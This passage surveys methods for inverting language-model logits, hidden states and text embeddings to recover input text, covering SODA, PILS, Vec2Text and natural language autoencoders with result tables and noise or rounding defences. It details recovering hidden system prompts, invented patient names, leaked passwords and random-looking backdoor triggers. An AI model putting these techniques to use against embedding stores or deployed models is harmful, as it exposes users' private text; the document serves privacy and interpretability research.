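Running 100 searches in parallel from different starting points recovered somewhat longer texts, including children's-story passages of up to 17 tokens and Reddit comments of up to 13. These are selected successes, so they don't give a success rate. On texts of 15 to 25 tokens with made-up personal data, SODA recovered no text completely. It recovered 139 of the roughly 20,000 private tokens in the test, or less than 1%.

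### Which parts of SODA matter

Skapars and colleagues removed the components of SODA and repeated the test on random inputs of one to ten tokens with TinyStories-33M.

| Version | Exact match |
| --- | --- |
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual bias correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Softmax scores with none of the three changes | 23.4% |
| Plain search over embeddings | 24.6% |

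The softmax scores don't improve the search much by themselves, since a plain search over embeddings does about as well. They help because they allow the other three changes. Decay is the clearest example, because shrinking the scores moves the input back towards an even mixture of tokens, which is a sensible neutral state, while shrinking an embedding moves it towards the zero vector, which has no special meaning as an input.

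Removing decay does the most damage, probably because early mistakes then become permanent. Once one token has nearly all the weight at a position, the gradients for the other tokens are close to zero. At λ = 0.96, the setting for GPT-2 XL, a score that the gradient no longer pushes up halves in 17 steps, so another token can replace it.

The resets and the missing bias correction probably work as a pair. Suppose the gradient stays the same for a while. Then t steps after a reset, SODA changes a score by the learning rate times

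(1 − β₁ᵗ) / √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

With the GPT-2 XL settings (β₁ = 0.93, β₂ = 0.995), this factor is about 1 at the first step, 2.3 at the tenth and 2.1 at the fiftieth, when the next reset comes. SODA therefore takes steps about twice the nominal size wherever the gradient is steady. With bias correction the factor would always be 1, and without resets it would fall back to about 1 over a few hundred steps. Either change loses the larger steps, which would explain why both reduce performance by almost the same amount. If this is right, a higher learning rate might achieve part of the same effect.

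Even the plain embedding search recovered twice as many inputs as GCG. For this problem, searching a continuous space seems to work better than searching only among real texts.

### Random strings and ordinary text

Random tokens are the hardest inputs for SODA. Skapars and colleagues compared them with natural text of the same lengths, again on TinyStories-33M. Children's stories resemble this model's training data (in-distribution), while Reddit comments do not (out-of-distribution). The researchers also tried adding a fluency penalty, which raises the error of texts to which the model assigns low probability.

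| Input text | Exact match | With fluency penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| Reddit comments | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| Children's stories | 95.7% | 98.1% |

The penalty has a drawback in principle, because the true text no longer has zero error. In practice, it improves results a little on natural text and worsens them somewhat on random strings. SODA keeps most of its advantage on natural text without the penalty.

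SIPIT, which uses the states of every position, showed the reverse pattern, inverting random sequences at least as quickly as ordinary prose. Skapars and colleagues speculate that a model's logits retain more about inputs like those it was trained on. That seems plausible for a single-vector target, where information about early tokens has to reach the last position. SIPIT doesn't depend on this, because it has a state for each token.

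### The comparison with a trained inverter

Skapars and colleagues also trained an inverter on the logits of TinyStories-33M. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a text-generating model with 60 million parameters, on random strings of one to ten tokens. It recovered 3.9% of the test strings exactly, compared with 79.5% for SODA.

The gap is very large, but the test removes a trained inverter's main advantage, which is that a few recovered words of ordinary text make the rest easier to guess. The test strings are made of independent random tokens, so knowing nine of them doesn't help predict the tenth, and the inverter has to extract every token from the logits alone.

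The training set was also small for such a task. It had 400,000 strings, a tenth of them held back for validation. If the rest were spread evenly over the ten lengths, there were about 36,000 of each. That many random draws cover about half of all one-token inputs but only about one in 70,000 two-token inputs. The inverter seems to have learned little beyond single tokens. Its token accuracy was 4.0%, barely above its exact-match rate, so it got almost no tokens right in the strings it did not fully recover. One-token inputs made up a tenth of the test set, enough to account for all its exact matches.

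However, the inverter had access only to the model's outputs. This handicap would hurt SODA much more, because SODA needs the model's weights to compute gradients.

Skapars and colleagues also trained inverters on natural text, but gave them 25 output tokens instead of logits. The table shows the percentage of inputs these inverters recovered exactly.

| Training text | Tested on random tokens | Tested on Reddit comments | Tested on children's stories |
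| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reddit comments | 0.3 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| Children's stories | 0.2 | 9.9 | 29.4 |

The same inverter design goes from 0.5% on random strings to 29.4% on children's stories when its training data matches the test, so random strings understate what a trained inverter can achieve. With the same 25 output tokens, SODA recovered 3.6% of random strings, compared with the inverter's 0.5%. But the test on natural text included neither SODA nor an inverter that reads logits, so it doesn't settle how the two methods compare on natural text with full logits.

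Results from other models provide a little more evidence. Morris and colleagues trained a larger, 222-million-parameter T5 model on 2.33 million natural prompts. Given the next-token probabilities of Meta's Llama-2 7B at one position, it exactly recovered 26.6% of new prompts of up to 64 tokens. Nazir and colleagues got 27.0% with their compressed version of the same probabilities. On prompts from sources outside the training data, scores for this model fell to between 4% and 11%.

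SODA would probably still do better than a trained inverter in a fair test on inputs of up to ten tokens. It recovers 88% to 96% of natural text at those lengths on TinyStories-33M, and an inverter would have to improve enormously to match that. The inverter may well do better on prompts of a few dozen tokens, since SODA recovered none of the texts with personal data. The inverter in that test recovered none of them either, and only four private tokens, but Skapars and colleagues had again trained it on random strings. A fair test would use an inverter trained on ordinary prompts.

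Recovering random strings matters in practice because some backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model, respond to triggers that look random. In under 1,000 steps, SODA recovered triggers including "bgZPVE7CL93KK" from the logits of a Pythia-1.4B model with such backdoors. Skapars and colleagues expect a trained inverter to rarely find such triggers, because they are deliberately unlike normal text.

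## How a trained inverter is built and what it learns

Because of how training works, the trained inverters that Skapars and colleagues tested did badly on random strings and much better on children's stories.

### From stored pairs to decoded text

For *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues built several inverters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including one that recovers text from the last token's state at layer 15.

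1. Run each training text through the target model, whose weights stay fixed, and save the activation next to the text. Li and colleagues used 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text.
2. Give a second language model an input that contains a placeholder token, and replace the placeholder's embedding with the saved activation.
3. Train the second model to output the original text.
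4. For a new activation, let the second model generate text one token at a time.

Step 2 often needs an adapter, a small network that sits between the two models. A layer-15 state differs from a token embedding in scale and coordinates, and if the second model is narrower, the state has too many dimensions for its input. *Rep2Text* (2025) trains an adapter that maps a last-token state into the second model's embedding space.

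Step 3 uses the same loss as ordinary language-model training, with the activation as an extra input. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) × sum over t of log q(xₜ given h, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

During training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted the wrong ones, which is called teacher forcing. Training can update the adapter alone or the second model as well, often through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

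This loss compares the inverter's predicted tokens with the original tokens, but doesn't measure whether the generated text would reproduce the activation when re-encoded. Vec2Text adds that check in a separate correction loop. Teacher forcing also makes training differ from use, because the inverter is trained to continue from correct tokens but later has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes.

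### Why the output stays fluent

The target model computes h from x by a fixed rule, and different texts almost never give the same h. A perfect inverter would therefore put all its probability on one text. Real inverters have limited size and limited training data, so they pick up only part of the information in h. Call that part e. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible answer:

q(x given h) = p(e given x) × p(x) / p(e)

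Here p(e given x) measures how well a text explains the evidence, and p(x), the prior, is how common the text is in the inverter's training data. The last factor is the same for every candidate. For a single token the rule becomes

log q(xₜ given h, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = log p(xₜ given x₁ … xₜ₋₁) + log [p(e given x₁ … xₜ) / p(e given x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

The first term is an ordinary language model's prediction of the next token, and the second is the evidence from the activation. When the inverter has extracted no information about a token, the second term is zero and the inverter outputs whatever usually comes next, so the text stays fluent even when the evidence is weak.

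A strong prior can also outweigh weak evidence from the activation. Suppose an activation fits one name three times as well as another, but the second name is thirty times as common in the training data. The inverter will then give the second name ten times the probability of the first.

An example from Morris and colleagues shows the effect of both terms. The hidden prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. Their inverter returned a well-formed question about whether J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1951, won the Pulitzer Prize that year. The inverter must have recovered the question's structure from the target model's probabilities, since it got that right. But it named the wrong book, and those probabilities favoured neither title. It then gave the year that matched the wrong title, because it was built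 from a model that had already learned when Salinger's novel came out. The prior therefore includes whatever that model learned before inversion training.

Training an inverter on different text gives it a different prior. *PTP* trains its inverse model from scratch on text generated by the target model, so the prior reflects what that model tends to write. The inverse model works backwards from a response, predicting the previous token at each step. Sampling from it gives several prompts that lead to similar responses.

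### From one set of logits to many

The inverter in the Steinbeck example started from T5, which the trained inverter in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* also uses. T5-base takes vectors of 768 numbers, but Llama-2 7B gives a probability for each of 32,000 tokens, and compressing them into one vector would lose information. Morris and colleagues therefore took the logarithms of the probabilities and split them into 42 pieces. They passed each piece through its own small network and gave T5 the results as if they were 42 words.

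Nazir and colleagues replaced this with PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences). It first uses their linear compression to reduce the log-probabilities to about the size of the model's hidden state, which is 4,096 numbers for Llama 2 7B. An adapter with one hidden layer then turns these numbers into a single input vector for T5. With one set of log-probabilities, PILS only matched the older inverter on Llama 2, so the older design evidently gained nothing from its 41 extra vectors.

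PILS uses the space it saves to give the inverter one vector for each token the target model generates. The first vector comes from the final state of the prompt's last token, and the others come from the states of the generated tokens. This is still far from a full-state target, because the inverter receives no states from earlier prompt tokens.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that PILS recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The familiar prompts are new examples from the same collection as the training data. The other two sets come from different sources. One contains instructions to write or edit code, and the other contains questions from Anthropic's data for training helpful and harmless assistants.

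| Steps in training | Steps in test | Familiar prompts | Code instructions | Anthropic questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

An inverter trained on 16 steps improves when it gets 32, which surprised Nazir and colleagues. Oddly, unfamiliar code instructions are also easier to recover than familiar prompts, probably because chat models restate the task. When asked for a Python script to find the average of numbers in an array, Llama 2 Chat began by saying that it was providing such a script. Nazir and colleagues found that many prompt tokens become recoverable only after the model has output the same word or a related one, although some are recoverable without such a hint. The 60.5% therefore partly reflects how much of the prompt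 the replies repeat or hint at. It is weak evidence that PILS can recover prompts from unfamiliar activations in general, and the results on the Anthropic questions are less encouraging.

Hidden system messages, the instructions a company puts before a user's prompt, were even harder to recover. PILS reached a token F1 of 38 on one set and 34 on another, rising to 51 and 44 after fine-tuning on 50 examples from each. For the base version of Llama 2, which hasn't had chat training, the best of 20 handwritten requests to repeat the prompt outperformed PILS on the two unfamiliar sets. It recovered 61.5% of the code instructions and 64.5% of the Anthropic questions, while PILS recovered 48.1% and 35.4%.

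PILS also transfers poorly to other models. Nazir and colleagues applied the 16-step inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct. For each Mistral output, they used least squares to find the Llama state whose scores for the tokens shared by both models best matched Mistral's. Token F1 on familiar prompts fell from 84.2 on Llama to 37.7 on Mistral. An older inverter that reads only the generated text scored 61.0 on Mistral. Nazir and colleagues suspect that PILS learns features specific to one model, which is plausible because two models can give similar answers while arranging their internal vectors quite differently.

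### One hidden state or all of them

Li and colleagues also trained an inverter that receives the layer-15 states of every token. They tested it and the single-state inverters on short factual phrases, which the training passages did not include, and scored the results with BLEU.

| Target model | Inverter | One state | All states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | T5-Base | 13.3 | not tested |
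| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.5 | 95.5 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | T5-Base | 4.4 | not tested |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct | 3.5 | 95.9 |

Given all the states, an inverter hardly relies on its prior, because each token has its own state. SIPIT has the same advantage, but the inverter works in a single pass and without a guarantee of exact recovery. For example, the inverter reconstructed "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" as "this is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow".

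The single-state outputs closely resemble the Steinbeck example. From the last state of "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", T5 produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The output kept the year and the move to a stadium but named a more famous stadium. For a release date of May 2, 2003, T5 produced September 23, 2003.

The vector has more than enough room for these phrases, which are around ten tokens long. By the capacity bound of Kuratov and colleagues, its 4,096 numbers of 16 bits could hold about 3,900 tokens. By the injectivity theorem, the state also almost surely determines the phrase. So the inverter made these errors because it failed to extract information that was there. Undertraining may explain some of them, since Li and colleagues stopped T5 after two days, before it had converged. T5's lead over the much larger Llama is also hard to interpret because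 their training recipes differed.

### Facts that come from the inverter

Some researchers train models to answer questions about an activation instead of reproducing its text. Li and colleagues call these models verbalizers. They tested one, LIT, which receives the states of every token, on six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly, and the same Llama model also averaged 64% when given the text instead of the activations. Success on these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads anything from the activations beyond the text.

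To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up foods, sports and countries and trained a target model on their biographies. The verbalizer, LIT, had not seen the biographies and got none of the answers right. When they taught it about the same people, its accuracy rose to 24%, averaged over six attributes. But it averaged 27% when only the verbalizer had learned about them, so its answers evidently came from its own weights.

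Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time or more. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations reached only about 25% accuracy, so the facts may not have been easy to read from them. The experiment shows that this verbalizer fills gaps from its own knowledge, but a better one might still recover some of the facts from the activations.

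### Sampling the texts that an activation does not separate

A single guess doesn't show which of its words the activation supports. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, sample many texts for the same activation and look at what they have in common. They define the ε-preimage of an activation h* as the set

{ x : d(f(x), h*) ≤ ε }

which contains every input whose activation lies within ε of the target. Whatever all these inputs share, the activation encodes. Whatever varies among them, it leaves undetermined at that tolerance. For a full hidden state and ε = 0, the set would almost surely contain only the original text. A positive ε ignores differences too small to have much effect on the activation.

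Huang and colleagues draw the samples from a trained inverter, which in most of their experiments is a transformer with only two layers. The inverter is trained for exact recovery, so ordinary sampling would cover too little of the set. They therefore add noise to the activation and sample at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. They then run every sample through the target model and sort the samples by how far their activations actually are from the target activation.

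In one experiment, a small model reads strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and has to output how many times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar, here 8. In another input, the letter is "g" and the count is 3. After attention in the first layer, the samples within ε all have "g" after the bar, but some have three "g"s before it and others have four. After that layer's small feed-forward network, only samples with three remain within ε. At the colon in the next layer, the samples within ε include strings with three "c"s or three "m"s, so the model has kept the count and largely dropped the letter, which it no longer needs.

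The method also explained the errors of a model that adds three-digit numbers. The samples showed that when the model predicts the first digit of the answer, it doesn't always have the carry from the ones place. That carry affects the first digit when the tens digits add up to 9, and its absence accounted for every mistake the model made on that digit. Huang and colleagues also examined 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had studied with various specialised tests, and the samples suggested a different interpretation for only three of them.

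Checking every sample with the target model keeps false members out of the set, so the main risk is missing members. If the inverter never generates some kind of text that belongs in the set, the set looks too uniform and the activation seems to encode more than it does. To check for this, Huang and colleagues listed all possible inputs in one experiment and elsewhere tried counterexamples by hand, all of which fell outside the set. But they trained each inverter on inputs for a particular task, so its samples are unlikely to reveal a completely different kind of text with a similar activation. Their largest target model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

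They also compare each sampled token's probability with and without the activation. The difference estimates the second term in Bayes' rule for that token. In the stadium example, this could show that the activation supported "2005" while "Emirates" came mostly from the prior.

### Describing an activation instead of recovering its text

Researchers who study a model often have the input already and want to know what the model has made of it. For this purpose, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, working mostly at Anthropic, train two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and tries to produce h again. Training minimises the average of

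‖h − R(z)‖²

Nobody has to supply a correct description. A good description is simply one that lets the reconstructor recover the vector.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients don't pass through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the model it started from.

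Both models start as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off after the layer in question. An untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries by reading each text and guessing what a language model would be thinking at the end of it.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Training on summaries gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

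This differs from re-encoding error because the reconstructor is trained with the verbalizer, and running a description through the target model wouldn't give the original activation back. The pair could in principle develop a code that reconstructs activations well but means nothing to a reader. Some early runs without the summaries drifted into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. In the finished versions, paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

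The descriptions also contain many false claims. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes are right more often than names, quotations and other details, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. False claims related to the subject help reconstruction more than unrelated ones, presumably because the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training, so reinforcement learning doesn't remove them, though it doesn't seem to be their main cause.

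Even so, the descriptions have led to findings that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. Anthropic's researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

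### Tests on Qwen3-8B

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Mossing also worked on the original study. The two researchers asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, first from the text and then from descriptions of a few activations that Qwen had produced while reading it. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text.

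This goes against Li and colleagues' finding that plain text did as well as the activations. The activations must have contained the information, since the verbalizer had no other access to the text. It is less clear whether Qwen itself had inferred the period or native language. The verbalizer may have learned to infer these from subtler traces, and its first training examples were descriptions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

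Longer training did not always help. Every test score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the verbalizer kept getting better at revealing a secret word that Qwen had learned to hide, but got worse at identifying a book's period and naming the method Qwen had used on a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops facts that contribute little to reconstructing the vector, even if an investigator would want them.

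They reduced the false claims with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which checked each description against the text. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer mostly learned to be vague. One description was only an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture. Applying the reward only for a final 50 rounds made claims considerably more accurate with little loss of detail.

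Giving the verbalizer states from many layers, plus a learned summary of earlier positions, also improved most scores. Another version received the states of 12 consecutive tokens and began to copy the input, with its longest verbatim quotation averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Copying is an effective way to earn the reward. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for this version's full descriptions.

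## Trained inverters that re-encode and correct their guesses

A one-shot inverter generates its text and stops, so nothing corrects a mistake such as the Emirates Stadium. Vec2Text re-encodes every guess and passes the result to a second trained model, the corrector, which rewrites the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. (Morris also led the work on next-token probabilities that gave the Steinbeck example.)

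These inverters recover text from embeddings. A text encoder turns a whole passage into one vector, its embedding, so that software can compare passages by meaning. Many companies keep these vectors in databases run by other firms. Morris and colleagues attacked the open encoder GTR-base, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which is available only through an API.

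### How one round of correction works

Write φ(x) for the embedding of a text x, and e for the target.

1. A one-shot inverter, a fine-tuned T5 with about 235 million parameters, reads e and generates a first guess.
2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives ê.
3. Small networks turn each of the three vectors e, ê and e − ê into 16 input vectors for the corrector. The tokens of the guess follow, so a 32-token guess makes an input of 80 vectors.
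4. The corrector, another T5, writes a complete new text, which becomes the guess for the next round.

To train the corrector, Morris and colleagues ran the first inverter on the training texts, embedded its guesses, and trained the corrector to output the true text. The corrector therefore trains only on first guesses, but in use it also corrects its own output, up to 50 times. This works, probably because the first guesses varied greatly in quality. Their average cosine similarity to the target was 0.924, with a wide spread, so even a guess that is already quite good resembles some of those the corrector was trained on.

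The re-encoding error, e − ê, guides the corrector's edits as gradients guide the search in GCG and SODA. The corrector has learned from examples which edits go with which errors, so it needs only the encoder's output, not its weights, and can attack a model behind an API. Like a search, it uses the error to improve its guess for each target, but it still depends on its training data, as a one-shot inverter does.

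One of the test sentences gave the birth date and birthplace of the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong day, year and town, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The next guess had the right year and added that Gass was a painter. The third was correct except for a missing comma after "August", and the fourth was exact.

With beam search, Vec2Text keeps several guesses instead of one. This stage is a full search, with a trained model proposing the candidates. In each round, Vec2Text generates b corrections for each of b guesses, embeds all b² corrections, and keeps the b closest to the target. With b = 8, that takes 64 encoder queries per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 3,144 queries per text with these settings in *Zero2Text*.

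### Accuracy in the 2023 tests

The table gives the percentage of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly, with token F1 in brackets. The test texts came from the same collections as the training texts.

| Encoder and text | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens of Wikipedia | 0.0 (67) | 40.6 (97) | 92.0 (99) |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens of web text | 0.0 (61) | 14.8 (87) | 60.9 (96) |
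| ada-002, about 81 tokens of web text | 0.6 (54) | 3.4 (78) | 8.0 (84) |

Most of the gain from correction comes early, with five rounds reaching 77% of the final BLEU score. Beam search then matters most for exact matches, since a text with 97% of its words right usually still contains an error.

Extra guesses without correction barely help. When Morris and colleagues took many outputs from the one-shot inverter and kept the one whose embedding was closest to the target, exact match on the Wikipedia passages rose from 0% to 1%. They also trained a corrector that could rewrite its guess but never received the guess's embedding. After 50 rounds it had recovered 4.2% of the passages, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector in the same test. (The 40.6% in the table is for the same kind of text and number of rounds, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

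The quality of the first guess has little effect on the final result. After 20 rounds, exact match was 51.6% when the corrector started from the inverter's guess, 50.0% when it started from random tokens, and 52.0% when it started from an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle. The corrector always receives the target embedding, so it can generate a new guess from that when the starting text is useless.

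Correction also fixes names that one-shot inverters tend to get wrong. On 32-token clinical notes with invented patient names, the first guess contained the right full name for 10.8% of notes, and the corrected text contained it for 89.2%. Only 26.0% of the notes were recovered exactly, but an attacker may care more about the name than about the rest.

On collections it had not seen in training, Vec2Text recovered short texts much more accurately than long ones. On Quora questions, which averaged about 16 tokens, it reached a token F1 of 98.6 and recovered 66% of them exactly. On collections where the texts filled the 128-token limit, token F1 was between about 50 and 65. Some of this drop may be due to subject matter, because the collections with the longest texts included biomedical papers and news.

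An inverter can also revise its text without querying the encoder during the attack. The inverter in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) starts from 32 blank positions and fills them in over eight passes, each of which can use the whole text so far. It is a third the size of Vec2Text's inverter and gets 81.3% of tokens right for the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. That leaves an average of six wrong tokens per text, so exact matches are probably rare unless the errors are concentrated in a few texts.

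### What the 2025 reproduction found

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran these tests with the original trained models. They confirmed the main result: their output exactly matched 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token web texts. Without beam search, they recovered 59.1% of the Wikipedia passages, well above the 40.6% in the original table.

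Seputis and colleagues could not check the 60.9%, because nobody had released the model trained on 32-token web texts. With the 128-token model instead, exact match was 4.8% and token F1 was 74, lower than the same model's 84 on texts more than twice as long. They conclude that Vec2Text is sensitive to text length, but length can't be the only cause, because this model almost perfectly recovers Quora questions that are half as long as the 32-token texts. The Quora questions are complete, whereas the 32-token texts are longer passages cut off partway. Few of the model's training passages, which were up to 128 tokens long, would have stopped so abruptly, and this may explain the lower scores.

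Results on unfamiliar collections held up less well. BLEU stayed almost the same on Quora, at 95.1, but fell from 80.7 to 57.7 on short news items and from 22.8 to 8.6 on biomedical abstracts. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used other versions of the model, and some tests had as few as 90 texts.

The study also tested leaked passwords, which look nothing like web passages, using 1,000 at each of three strength levels. The inverter for ada-002 exactly recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The hard group includes both passwords made of recognisable pieces, such as "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", and ones without them, such as "5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI". The recovered 4% may be mostly the first type, but the study doesn't give a breakdown.

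The inverter for GTR-base recovered no passwords. Seputis and colleagues suggest that its smaller training set may be the reason. It may also have failed because its training texts were Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, few of which would have ended after three or four tokens.

For anyone with limited computing time, they found that adding rounds usually pays off before widening the beam.

### Why noise misleads the corrector

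Morris and colleagues tested a simple defence of adding Gaussian noise to every number in the embedding. BLEU fell from 80 to 72 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and to 10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even at 0.01, the embeddings remained almost as useful for finding documents. Seputis and colleagues saw the same pattern.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, explain why correction suffers so much. If the attacker can use only the noisy encoder, the target carries noise ε₁ and the embedding of the guess carries separate noise ε₂. The corrector therefore receives

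(φ(x) − φ(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

where x is the true text and x̂ is the guess. The first bracket shrinks as the guess improves, but the second doesn't. For 768 numbers and a standard deviation of 0.01, the second bracket has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the noise in one embedding. Late in the process, the corrector is mostly responding to noise.

An attacker can remove ε₂, the noise in the guess's embedding, by embedding the same guess many times and averaging, or by running a clean copy of an open encoder. The noise in the target remains. It lowers the cosine similarity between a GTR-base embedding and its clean version to 0.918, so the noisy target is about as far from the clean one as a typical first guess was from its target in Vec2Text's training.

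Wang and colleagues put a denoiser in front of both the inverter and the corrector. A denoiser normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean vectors, but they assume that the attacker never sees a clean one. They therefore use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives the expected error of a denoiser h from noisy vectors alone. For a noisy vector y with d numbers and noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate is

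‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. A denoiser that does nothing, h(y) = y, shows how this works. Its first term is 0 and its divergence is d, so the estimate comes to dσ², which is exactly the expected squared length of the noise it left in.

The table shows BLEU, with token F1 in brackets, at a noise level of 0.01. GTE-base is another open text encoder.

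| Version of Vec2Text | GTR-base | GTE-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained and tested on clean embeddings | 63 (87) | 44 (76) |
| Trained on clean, tested on noisy | 13 (50) | 8 (32) |
| Trained and tested on noisy | 19 (58) | 12 (40) |
| With the denoiser | 49 (77) | 32 (63) |

Most of the protection from adding noise disappears once the attacker trains on noisy embeddings. A GTR-base attack trained at a noise level of 0.01 still reached a BLEU score of 40 at 0.02. More noise would eventually stop the attack, but Morris and colleagues found that the embeddings were useless for retrieval at 0.1.

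Seputis and colleagues propose rounding embeddings to 8 bits as a simpler defence. In their tests this cut BLEU from 59 to 19 on one collection and from 36 to 27 on another, with almost no effect on retrieval. The size of the effect is surprising because the rounding errors are so small. No number in a vector of length 1 can exceed 1, so 8-bit rounding causes a typical error of at most about 0.002, and usually much less because most of the numbers are small. Noise of 0.001 had lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score by only a tenth. Someone should repeat this test before relying on the defence, preferably against an inverter trained on rounded embeddings.

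### Commercial embedding models in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained an inverter and a corrector for each on 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, then tested them on 800 texts of each of five types, all 60 to 80 characters long. The attack used at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

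| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

All of these texts come from outside the training collection. Elaasar and Lopes did not test on held-out MS MARCO passages, so there is no within-domain figure for comparison.

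The drop from 92% in 2023 doesn't show that encoders have become safer, because GTR-base is the same encoder in both studies and its score fell too. The 92% came from an inverter trained specifically on 32-token passages and tested on familiar text, with 50 rounds and beam search. Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating their numbers as a repeat of that test. The nearest 2023 result is probably the 66% on Quora questions, which were also short and from an unfamiliar source. Beam search at least doubled exact match in each of the main 2023 tests, so 47% without it is not obviously worse.

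The high score on health-related instructions may be due in large part to stock phrasing. Many health questions begin by asking for the symptoms of something, and an inverter can guess the rest of such a phrase without much help from the embedding. The study has no control that measures how much guessing contributes by giving the inverter the wrong embedding or none. The lower scores for paraphrases also suggest that stock phrasing helps, since paraphrases keep the meaning of the original instructions but use less predictable wording.

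The ranking of the encoders is also uncertain, because it follows both the size of the embeddings and the length of training. GTR-base embeddings have 768 numbers, and their inverter had 34,194 training steps. The figures are 1,024 and 45,592 for mistral-embed, and 1,536 and 136,772 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. With one training run per encoder, it is unclear whether OpenAI's embeddings reveal more or their inverter was just better trained.

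### ZSInvert: no inverter for each encoder

Vec2Text needs a new inverter and corrector for every encoder, and training them takes a lot of data. Kim and colleagues trained both on only 1,000 pairs of texts and their text-embedding-3-small embeddings. The first guesses were poor and correction made no real difference, which suggests that feedback helps only when the corrector has been trained on enough data to use it.

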